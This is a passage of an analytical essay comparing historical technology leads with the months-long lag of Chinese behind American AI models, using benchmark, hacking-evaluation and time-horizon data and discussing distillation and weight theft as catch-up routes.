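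|---|---|---|---|
| British textile machinery | About 20 years before an American copy; over a century in sales | Bans on exporting machines and on emigration by artisans | Emigrants carried the know-how |
| American atomic bomb | Four years | Secrecy and attempts to corner uranium | A Soviet crash programme, helped by spies |
| American memory chips | About 12 years | Experience and patents | Japanese factories had fewer defects |
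| American solar panels and Japanese batteries | About 40 and 20 years | Experience and patents | Larger-scale production, eventually in China |
| Western jet engines | Over 50 years so far | Tacit knowledge and safety certification | Followers struggle with materials and reliability |
| ASML's most advanced lithography machines | About seven years of large-scale use so far | Specialised suppliers, tacit knowledge and export bans | No rival has a machine that makes chips |

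These six cases are famous because of how they turned out. Few people write the history of a lead that faded slowly and harmed nobody, so we can't conclude that two-thirds of all leads end because four of these six did. Six cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. ASML may still be ahead because its machines are so complex, or just because its lead is young. The cases are more useful for showing how followers got what they lacked and where they got stuck.

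### Textile machinery and the atomic bomb

Britain already barred skilled artisans from taking their trades abroad, and from the 1770s it also banned the export of textile machines. Neither ban worked for long. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice to one of Arkwright's partners, sailed to America in 1789 without any drawings, and by the end of 1790 he had similar machines running in Rhode Island. Because one person could memorize the design, searching ships for machines and plans could not keep it in Britain. Britain ended the emigration ban in 1824 and the machinery ban in 1843.

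Britain kept its lead in the industry after losing the secret. In 1913, it still had about two-fifths of the world's cotton spindles. Its machine makers equipped whole mills in Russia, India and Japan, and sent engineers to set them up. Japan overtook Britain as the largest exporter of cotton cloth in the 1930s. By then Japan was also ahead in some of the machinery. In 1929 Platt Brothers, the leading British manufacturer, had bought the rights to an automatic loom from the Japanese inventor Sakichi Toyoda.

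The atomic bomb was much harder to build, but the American monopoly lasted only from July 1945 to August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

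Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. By that estimate, the monopoly would have lasted five or six years without spying, still far less than Groves expected. Even with stolen plans, the Soviet Union needed uranium, reactors and plants for extracting plutonium. Getting these took four years after Hiroshima, although the whole American project had taken about three. Hiroshima had also shown everyone, without any spying, that a bomb was possible, and the American government published an outline of its methods the same month.

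Building a first nuclear bomb is a fixed threshold that followers eventually reach, because the bomb only has to work once, and the Soviet government would do almost anything to get one. The American lead in the number of bombs lasted much longer. The United States had well over 100 when the Soviet Union tested its first, and the Soviet arsenal became larger only in the late 1970s.

### Memory chips, solar panels and batteries

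Intel brought out the first commercially successful modern memory chip in 1970, and American firms dominated the market for the rest of the decade. By the early 1980s, Japanese firms were outselling them. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that many Americans feared Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating industries like this one.

The hard part of the memory chip business was making millions of chips without defects. The design was not much of a secret. If a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips, costs $1,000 to process and holds 200 chips, each good chip costs $25 when 40 of them work and $6.25 when 160 do. Engineers raise the number of working chips by tracing defects in their own factory, and little of what they learn ends up in patents or papers. In 1980, Hewlett-Packard reported that memory chips from its American suppliers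 failed several times as often as Japanese ones.

Tacit knowledge usually protects the leader, but here the followers acquired more of it by building more factories and running them better. Korea then overtook Japan in the same way. Samsung licensed an early design from the American firm Micron, kept investing when prices collapsed and rivals cut back, and took the lead in the 1990s. Each new generation of chip needed a new production line, which gave followers with enough money another chance to catch up. Intel left the memory business in 1985 and prospered by making processors instead, much as countries in the trade data replaced their fading advantages with new ones.

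The lead in solar panel production similarly passed from the United States to Japan, then briefly to Germany, and to China by about 2008. Chinese firms bought complete production lines from Western equipment makers, so much of the know-how came with the machines. They also hired people who had trained abroad. Since then, scale has mattered more than any single invention. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number ever made. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price by almost 90%.

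Sony sold the first lithium-ion cells in 1991, and Japanese firms led for about two decades before Korean and then Chinese firms passed them. China now makes about three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells and more than four-fifths of its solar panels. To guard its battery lead, the Chinese government restricted exports of technology for making some battery materials in 2025, as Britain once restricted exports of spinning machines.

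### Jet engines

Jet engines used to be fairly easy to copy. In 1946, the British government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union some of its Nene engines, which were among the best in the world. Soviet engineers copied them without a licence, and four years later the copies were powering MiG-15 fighters over Korea.

The turbine blades in modern jet engines spin in gas hotter than the metal's melting point, so they need special crystal structures and tiny cooling holes. Gilli and Gilli (2019) report in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing an engine for its combat aircraft. One exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers reportedly still hadn't found the main cause of the engine's problems. At one point, the engines in a Chinese version of Russia's Su-27 fighter needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours,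 compared with every 400 for the original.

China now builds its J-20 stealth fighters with Chinese engines, and has flown the aircraft with the more powerful engine it wanted from the start. Its C919 airliner still uses an American-French engine, the LEAP-1C. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (Yu, 2026) reports that the Chinese replacement has completed most of its certification tests and may be approved in 2027 or 2028. The first LEAP engine was certified in 2015, so the Chinese engine would be certified 12 or 13 years later.

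That may overstate the gap, because the Chinese engine is supposed to use 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C, though this is a target. Even after the engine is approved, the C919 must be certified again with it, the manufacturer must show that it can produce the engine consistently, and airlines will want to see what it costs to run and maintain. Yu notes that the United States temporarily suspended exports of the LEAP-1C during the 2025 trade dispute. China therefore has good reason to want its own engine even if it is no better.

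### Lithography

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines. The machine produces the light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second with a laser. Extremely smooth mirrors then direct the light onto the silicon. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, while the light source comes from Cymer, an American firm that ASML bought in 2013.

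Japanese and American laboratories, rather than ASML, did much of the early research on EUV lithography. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, eventually gave up on selling EUV machines. ASML delivered its first test machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin large-scale production with EUV until 2019. A follower now has to learn what ASML and its suppliers know, and the Dutch government doesn't allow exports of EUV machines to China.

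China is trying to catch up with two generations of the technology at once. The older generation, immersion lithography, uses deep ultraviolet light and a thin layer of liquid over the silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that a state-owned company planned to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with about 130 a year for ASML. Many key parts still come from Japan. A Chinese machine that began trials in 2025 has drawn comparisons with an ASML model from 2008, which suggests a calendar lag of around 17 years. China remains a big customer of ASML, accounting for about 16% of its sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

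China has done much better with other chipmaking equipment than with lithography. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese suppliers' share of Chinese purchases in 2025 was above 40% for machines that etch silicon or deposit thin films on it, but only 18% for lithography. The same government supported all of these industries, so the difference probably has a lot to do with how hard each machine is to make.

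A laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It generates EUV light but had not yet printed a chip when Tom's Hardware described it in mid-2026. The Chinese government is aiming for working chips in 2028, though people familiar with the project thought 2030 more realistic. One Chinese team had reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts for ASML's production machines. In October 2026 a start-up showed a 15-watt light source with 90% Chinese components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within the next decade.

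ASML's history gives a rough check on these dates. The company took 13 years to get from test machines to large-scale use. At the same pace, China would get there in 2038. If China needed only 70% of that time, the average for imitators in Mansfield's data, it would get there in 2034. Both estimates may be optimistic, because ASML's test machines could already print patterns.

China may also get around the problem. Chipmakers can print finer circuits with older machines by exposing or etching each layer several times, although this costs more and causes more defects. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that Huawei has filed patents on a version of this technique with four patterning steps. ASML can therefore keep its lead in lithography while its machines give its customers a smaller lead in chips.

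### Why complex weapons became harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying the leader's weapons has become harder because weapons are so much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Many scholars of international relations have assumed instead that followers can copy weapons cheaply, and that globalisation and hacking make this easier still.

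Suppose each component has a one-in-100,000 chance of a serious fault. An aircraft with 500 components would have no such faults 99.5% of the time, but one with 300,000 would have none only 5% of the time. To match the simpler aircraft's reliability, its components would need a fault rate 600 times lower. Real aircraft have backups for many parts, so this calculation overstates the risk, but it shows why a follower that is slightly less precise can end up with a much worse aircraft.

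Gilli and Gilli argue that followers could once use their ordinary factories and engineers to make weapons, as car makers did in both world wars, and that the leader's knowledge was simple enough to write down. They think these conditions now rarely hold. Today, thousands of people each know a small part of how to build a fighter jet, so no single defector or stolen file is enough to copy one. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli adds that stolen designs may be out of date and often leave out how to make the materials or fit the parts together.

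Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States tried to reproduce a material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. According to Gilli and Gilli, remaking it took ten years and more than $90 million.

Their main evidence is a comparison of two countries that tried to match a rival's weapon. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all others obsolete, and Germany matched it within three to five years. China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had stolen American designs and probably had access to the wreckage of an American stealth aircraft, yet its J-20 did not enter service until 2017 and was still inferior to the American F-22. The F-22 had also taken about 20 years, so imitation saved China almost no time. Gilli and Gilli estimate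 that China saved 14% to 20% per aircraft, though the prices they cite imply 16% to 30%.

They consider this a hard test for their theory, since China had more money, more foreign investment and much better spies than imperial Germany. But Germany already had world-class steel and chemical industries in 1906, while China in the 1990s had experience making only old Soviet designs. Some of the difference between the two cases may therefore come from how far behind each country started. If so, China's next aircraft should take less time.

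Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), objects that Gilli and Gilli pay too little attention to the law and the arms trade. Governments need export controls because technical barriers alone aren't high enough, and patents and other intellectual property rules may also slow followers down. One of Gilli and Gilli's examples supports him. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union solved this by illegally buying better machines from Japanese and Norwegian companies. Complexity protects a lead much less if the leader's allies sell the missing equipment.

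Followers may not need to copy the leader's weapon. Gady points out that an anti-ship missile costs around a million dollars and an American aircraft carrier over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli accepts the objection but replies that China is also building carriers and fighters, so it presumably doesn't think missiles are enough. He also said in 2019 that the debate over drone warfare had almost faded away, but cheap drones have since become one of the main weapons in the Russia-Ukraine war.

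AI seems to combine the easiest of these cases to copy with the hardest. Schneider and Mittelsteadt, in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, argue that algorithms are simple to learn from, whereas China has struggled to turn blueprints into a commercial jet. A trained AI model is also a file, so a thief who copies it has the whole product. But the thief would still need skilled researchers and a great deal of compute to develop the next model, and the best AI chips come from factories that use ASML's machines.

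### Ding's argument that spreading a technology matters more

In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding uses past shifts in economic power to defend his view that spreading a general-purpose technology matters more than inventing it. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, discuss his historical cases:

| Period | Leader in prominent new industries | What Ding thinks decided the outcome |
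|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain, in textiles and steam | Britain spread mechanisation across many industries |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Germany, in chemicals | The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts |
| Late twentieth century | Japan, in consumer electronics and memory chips | The United States spread computers more widely |

Ding attributes these differences to education. Britain had institutes that gave evening lectures to mechanics, and the United States later trained large numbers of engineers and computer scientists. A large supply of people who could adapt the technology to their own industries was more important than a few brilliant inventors. On this account, it didn't matter much that Slater took Arkwright's machine to America, or that Japan took the market for memory chips.

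Japan is probably Ding's strongest case. If leading in new industries were enough, Japan should have overtaken the United States in the 1990s, and it didn't. David Kang, one of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, thinks the simpler explanation is that Japan had too few people, though he also blames its failure to reform its economy. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since its output per person reached about 85% of the American level in the early 1990s and its total output about 71%. Japan's smaller population helps explain why it didn't overtake the United States in total output, but not why American productivity grew faster afterwards.

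Daniel Drezner's objection is more serious. He argues that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can get some idea early on by counting how many different kinds of patents mention a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen find a similar problem with education, since Ding doesn't specify beforehand which institutions will spread a technology well. With so few cases, it would be easy to find some institution that the winner had and the loser lacked. Ding also tests his theory on computer use in a larger group of countries, which helps, but none of those comparisons involves one great power overtaking another.

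In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, Ding said he was trying to explain only how technology could have made Britain's economy more productive than others, not everything about Britain's rise. Such gains can take decades. Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote his estimate that more than 50 years passed before key inventions in electricity transformed productivity in manufacturing. A two-year lead in AI could therefore matter little for long-run growth but still endanger other countries if it produced a decisive weapon, as the American nuclear lead did in 1945.

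Ding thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because it has more people with the necessary skills outside a few top companies. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception to his theory, since it can replace workers and might help spread itself. If AI systems could do the engineering needed to put AI to use, a country with few engineers could adopt it quickly, and the advantage Ding considers most important would be easier to copy.

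## Benchmark comparisons of leading and following AI models

AI models are much easier to compare than jet engines, because anyone with access to two models can give them the same test. On most such tests, or benchmarks, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to nine months. Estimates differ mainly because researchers use different tests and disagree about what counts as catching up. The lag shrank a lot in 2024 and has changed much less since. But AI is now improving faster, so each month of lag means a bigger difference in what the models can do.

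### Turning test scores into months

A calendar lag is the time since the leader first scored as high as the follower does now, so measuring it requires test results going back months or years. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure all models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Models from 2023 would fail almost every question on a hard test from 2026, and the newest models get nearly everything right on many tests from 2023, so neither kind of test can track a lag over the whole period.

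Epoch AI tries to solve this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on a single scale. A statistical model estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is, both at once. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses a simple version of the same idea:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

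A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model one unit more capable solves it 73% of the time. Two models can be compared even if they weren't run on the same tests. If GPT-4 and o1 were both run on some older tests, and o1 and GPT-5 on some newer ones, then GPT-4 and GPT-5 can be compared through o1.

On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year from then until the end of 2025. Many scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, or about two months of progress at the later pace, so a difference of a month or two between estimated lags means very little.

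### Chinese and open-weight models on Epoch AI's index

The average lag of seven months for Chinese models covers the period from 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day and averaged the results. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so it ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag began when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. No Chinese model came within a point of GPT-4 until DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024.

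DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the first Chinese model to shock American investors and politicians. It scored 139 on the ECI, above OpenAI's four-month-old o1-preview (135) and below the finished o1 (142), which had been out for about a month.

A different measure gave a similar result. The research group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. R1's time horizon was 27 minutes, longer than o1-preview's 22 but shorter than o1's 39. OpenAI widened its lead in April 2025 by releasing o3, which had a time horizon of 91 minutes.

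Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The best American models are closed, so customers can use them only through services that the developer controls. The lag of open models behind closed ones is therefore largely the lag of Chinese models behind American ones, yet Epoch AI's figures for the open-model lag are much shorter than those for the Chinese lag. Epoch AI put the open-model lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

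One reason is that some open models are American. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, was statistically level with the best closed model until OpenAI's o1-mini came out that September.

The definition of catching up probably matters more. In the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times with resampled test results. An open model counted as having caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it could count even if its estimated score was lower. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

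The capability gap is more consistent with a lag of six months. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points in the first five months of 2026, which is a little over six months of progress at 15 points a year. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, also differ by about 8 points.

The rise in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four does not show that open models were falling further behind. The October figure was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI also changed its method, averaging over scores in October and over days in May.

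### Public tests and unseen tests

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own results, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI ran a different set of tests and found that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Some of CAISI's scores show where the extra six months came from:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
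|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language, unseen) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly unseen) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges, public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

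Public test questions circulate online, so a model may be trained on them. Developers can also choose training data and methods that raise scores on the tests whose results they intend to publish. Neither can raise scores on a test like PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has kept private. PortBench and the public SWE-Bench Verified both test software skills, yet V4 was 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench and only seven behind on SWE-Bench Verified. Epoch AI also thinks open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores.

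But tuning can't explain everything in the table, because V4 was also far behind on the hacking challenges, which are public. Some of V4's apparent parity on public tests comes from tests that had become too easy to separate the best models, which score close to 100%. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 gave nine right answers for every wrong one and GPT-5.5 gave 24, although their scores are only six percentage points apart.

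On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

CAISI is part of the US government and may therefore favour American models, but it committed to its set of tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. Its later results for a different Chinese developer were also more favourable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall, a lag of about six months, and Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in hacking, a lag of about four months.

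Z.ai had placed its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8. Small choices in testing also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions, and without it the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

### Votes, rankings and the two Kimi models

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the building of the part of a website that users see. The results came from Arena, which asks people to compare answers from two unnamed models. K3 also placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking for text.

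A week later, the American and British governments' testing institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, published a joint assessment of K3's hacking abilities. One test required a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

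Both sets of results can be right. Someone who asks for a web page can see whether it looks good, but can't easily tell which of two models would still be working correctly after 20 hours. Most everyday requests are also well within the abilities of any leading model, so votes on them mainly reflect style and small differences in quality. On long tasks, though, small differences in reliability build up over many steps.

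Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual report, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. This figure also comes from Arena's ratings, which work like chess ratings. With ratings around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage itself means almost nothing because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the same votes would produce a lead of 1.6%. Converting the lead into months would also require knowing how fast the leader's rating was rising.

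Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on October 23. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the model 55 points on an index of ten tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists comparable scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. On this index, a Chinese model was ahead of the flagship models from OpenAI and Google. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports Artificial Analysis' estimate that releasing K3.1 Pro's weights would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3.

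These gaps are hard to compare over time. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. GPT-6 Astra, a later flagship from the same company, scored seven points lower than GPT-5.5. It is unlikely to be that much worse, so Artificial Analysis had presumably made the index harder in between. By December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave K3.1 Pro a lower score than before, 46 or 47, which was 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models. New American models could have widened the gap, but they can't have lowered K3.1 Pro's own score. Another revision of the index or a test with different settings might explain the drop.

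Calendar lags avoid this problem, as long as both models are scored on the same version of a test. On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. By this measure, the best recent American open model, Ergo, was about three months further behind than the best Chinese one, K3.1 Pro. Britain's AISI found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that K3.1 Pro matched a June 2026 model on three new simulated networks. That is a lag of four months if measured to K3.1 Pro's release, or five if measured to the day Moonshot published the weights.

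### Models that the leaders have not released

Public tests compare the models that companies choose to offer. Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons, so its estimates may understate the true gap. AISI likewise notes that Mythos 5, which K3.1 Pro matched, was not Anthropic's best model.

The measured length of a lead can depend on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released a version of it in April 2025. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, comparisons of released models set it against o1, although OpenAI had already shown a better model. Counting from the announcement would add four months to the time Chinese developers needed to match o3. Followers may also hold models back, but outsiders know too little about either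 side's unreleased models to adjust the estimates for them.

Public comparisons overstate the gap for some purposes. CAISI tested the closed American models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards switched off, to measure their maximum capability. Ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can remove any safeguards it has. A criminal may therefore gain more from an open model that is several months behind than from the best closed one.

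### What a lag of months is worth

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A follower seven months behind would then have a time horizon about a quarter as long as the leader's:

2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.8

METR's November report put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks. A follower with a seven-month lag would manage about seven hours, roughly a day's work rather than most of a week's. The same lag would mean only a twofold difference at the doubling time of about seven months that METR had estimated in March 2025.

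This calculation assumes that followers trail by as many months on long tasks as on other tests, but they may trail by more. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on 70 short hacking tasks and by nearly seven months on simulated networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

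On ordinary tests too, the same lag in months can produce a large or small gap in scores, depending on how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models answer questions about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. If the rise was steady, that lag meant a gap of about 36 percentage points. Once the leaders approach 100%, the same lag will produce almost no gap.

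The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has published an argument that a lead of months is effectively a tie. This is reasonable by historical standards. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, and China's airliner engine is due to be certified 12 or 13 years after its Western rival. Getting the best model seven months later will also make little difference to a factory that needs three years to reorganise itself around AI.

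The argument also works well for fixed thresholds. According to Epoch AI's list, GLM-5.3 used published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Such attacks do not require the world's best model. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, a few months in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available to everyone.

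In a direct contest, however, a fourfold difference in time horizon could matter a great deal, even if it comes from a lag of only seven months. Brookings' description fits best when the follower will have time to use the capabilities it gains by catching up, and worst when the leader can use those months to do something decisive or to speed up its own research. Benchmarks can measure the size of the difference but not whether it would be decisive.

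### Whether the lag has changed since 2023

Epoch AI's published scores make it possible to check how long Chinese developers took to equal particular American models:

| American model | First Chinese model to score at least as high | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 18 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 6 months |
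| o1, December 2024 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 7 months |
| o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 months |

The first figure falls to 14 months if DeepSeek-V2's near tie with GPT-4 counts as a match. Either way, Chinese developers were much further behind in 2023 than they have been since. The other four figures rise slightly, but the scores are uncertain by two or three points, so the rise may not be real.

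METR's older measurements suggest that the lag on long tasks may have grown during 2025. DeepSeek's R1 had a time horizon of 27 minutes, which an American model had first passed three months before R1's release. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 54 minutes, which an American model had first passed more than eight months earlier. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 13 to 51 minutes for R1 and from 25 to 98 minutes for K2 Thinking.

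Hacking tests suggest the opposite. AISI found that open models from the first nine months of 2025 trailed by six to ten months, while those it tested in mid-2026 trailed by four to seven. It could not yet tell whether followers would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months. In December, after K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model from June, AISI judged that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

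The gap may have narrowed further in the second half of 2026. Raschka's estimate of 93 days for K3.1 Pro is shorter than any lag in the table, and CAISI's estimate of the best Chinese model's lag fell from eight months with DeepSeek V4 to six with GLM-5.2. But researchers usually test a following model soon after its release, when its lag is shortest. According to 佘, Chinese companies released nothing that attracted much attention for more than two months before K3.1 Pro, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models. An estimate made in early October would therefore have shown a longer Chinese lag than one made in early November.

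The lag in months has therefore fallen since 2023, mostly in 2024, and any change since 2024 is too small to distinguish from noise. Over the same period, the American frontier's rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled. Chinese developers must have sped up by about as much to stay six to nine months behind. They seem either to have gained access to whatever made the leaders faster or to have found something of their own that worked as well.

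## Evidence on what closes AI gaps and what keeps them open

Chinese developers have stayed within six to nine months of the American frontier with far less compute. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is about four years behind its American rival Nvidia. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips, and compute were all that mattered, their models would also be about four years behind. Something else must explain most of the difference, and researchers disagree about what.

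### Published research, open weights and people

Followers can get much of what they need for free. DeepSeek developed and published a way for models to handle long texts with less computation, and its competitor Z.ai then adopted it, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), given to a committee of the US Congress. Open-weight models save followers even more work, because developers can start from a model that someone else has trained. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, says that researchers in the US and China used to experiment on Meta's Llama models, but that most now use Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

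Lambert thinks that Chinese labs gain a lot from building openly on one another's work. Silicon Valley has a less official version, in which employees talk with friends about the latest technical secrets of their models.

But the best American models are mostly closed, while Chinese companies release theirs with detailed technical reports. Open publication therefore mainly spreads knowledge among followers and from followers to the leader. It helps explain why China has so many good laboratories, but not how the best of them keeps up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

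Researchers who leave a company can take unpublished knowledge with them. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. This shows that China has plenty of people who can understand and extend a new method, like Nelson and Phelps's better-educated farmers, but it doesn't show how many of them have worked at the leading American laboratories or what they learned there.

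### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The developer benefits from training it didn't pay for, and it needs only the access any customer has.

An Anthropic report attributes large distillation campaigns to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. According to Chan, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide who ran them. These reports are evidence that someone collected a great many answers from these companies' models, but they don't show how much the answers improved the models trained on them.

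There is no agreed estimate of how much distillation contributes to the catch-up. Lambert thinks constant distillation probably explains a large part of it. Chan thinks it can't explain all of it, because distillation improves a model only up to a point and American researchers recognise real innovations in the Chinese laboratories' papers. Both could easily be right, since neither estimates how many months distillation accounts for. The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, but only the developers have the data, and they have little reason to publish the result.

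Distillation also takes time. A follower can start only when it gets access to the stronger model, and it must then collect that model's answers, train on them and test the result. Distillation can narrow the gap to a few months, but it can't close it while the leader keeps improving.

Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts rather than by imitating a teacher model. If distillation had been the main thing keeping the gap small, the Chinese lag should have grown as reinforcement learning spread, but it hasn't clearly done so. Either Chinese developers still gain a good deal from distillation, or they have become good at reinforcement learning themselves.

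### Theft of model weights

A follower that stole the weights of the leader's best model would close the gap in a day, but the gap might reopen. If the follower then improved at two-thirds of the leader's pace, it would be four months behind again after a year. It would also need enough chips to run the model on a useful scale.

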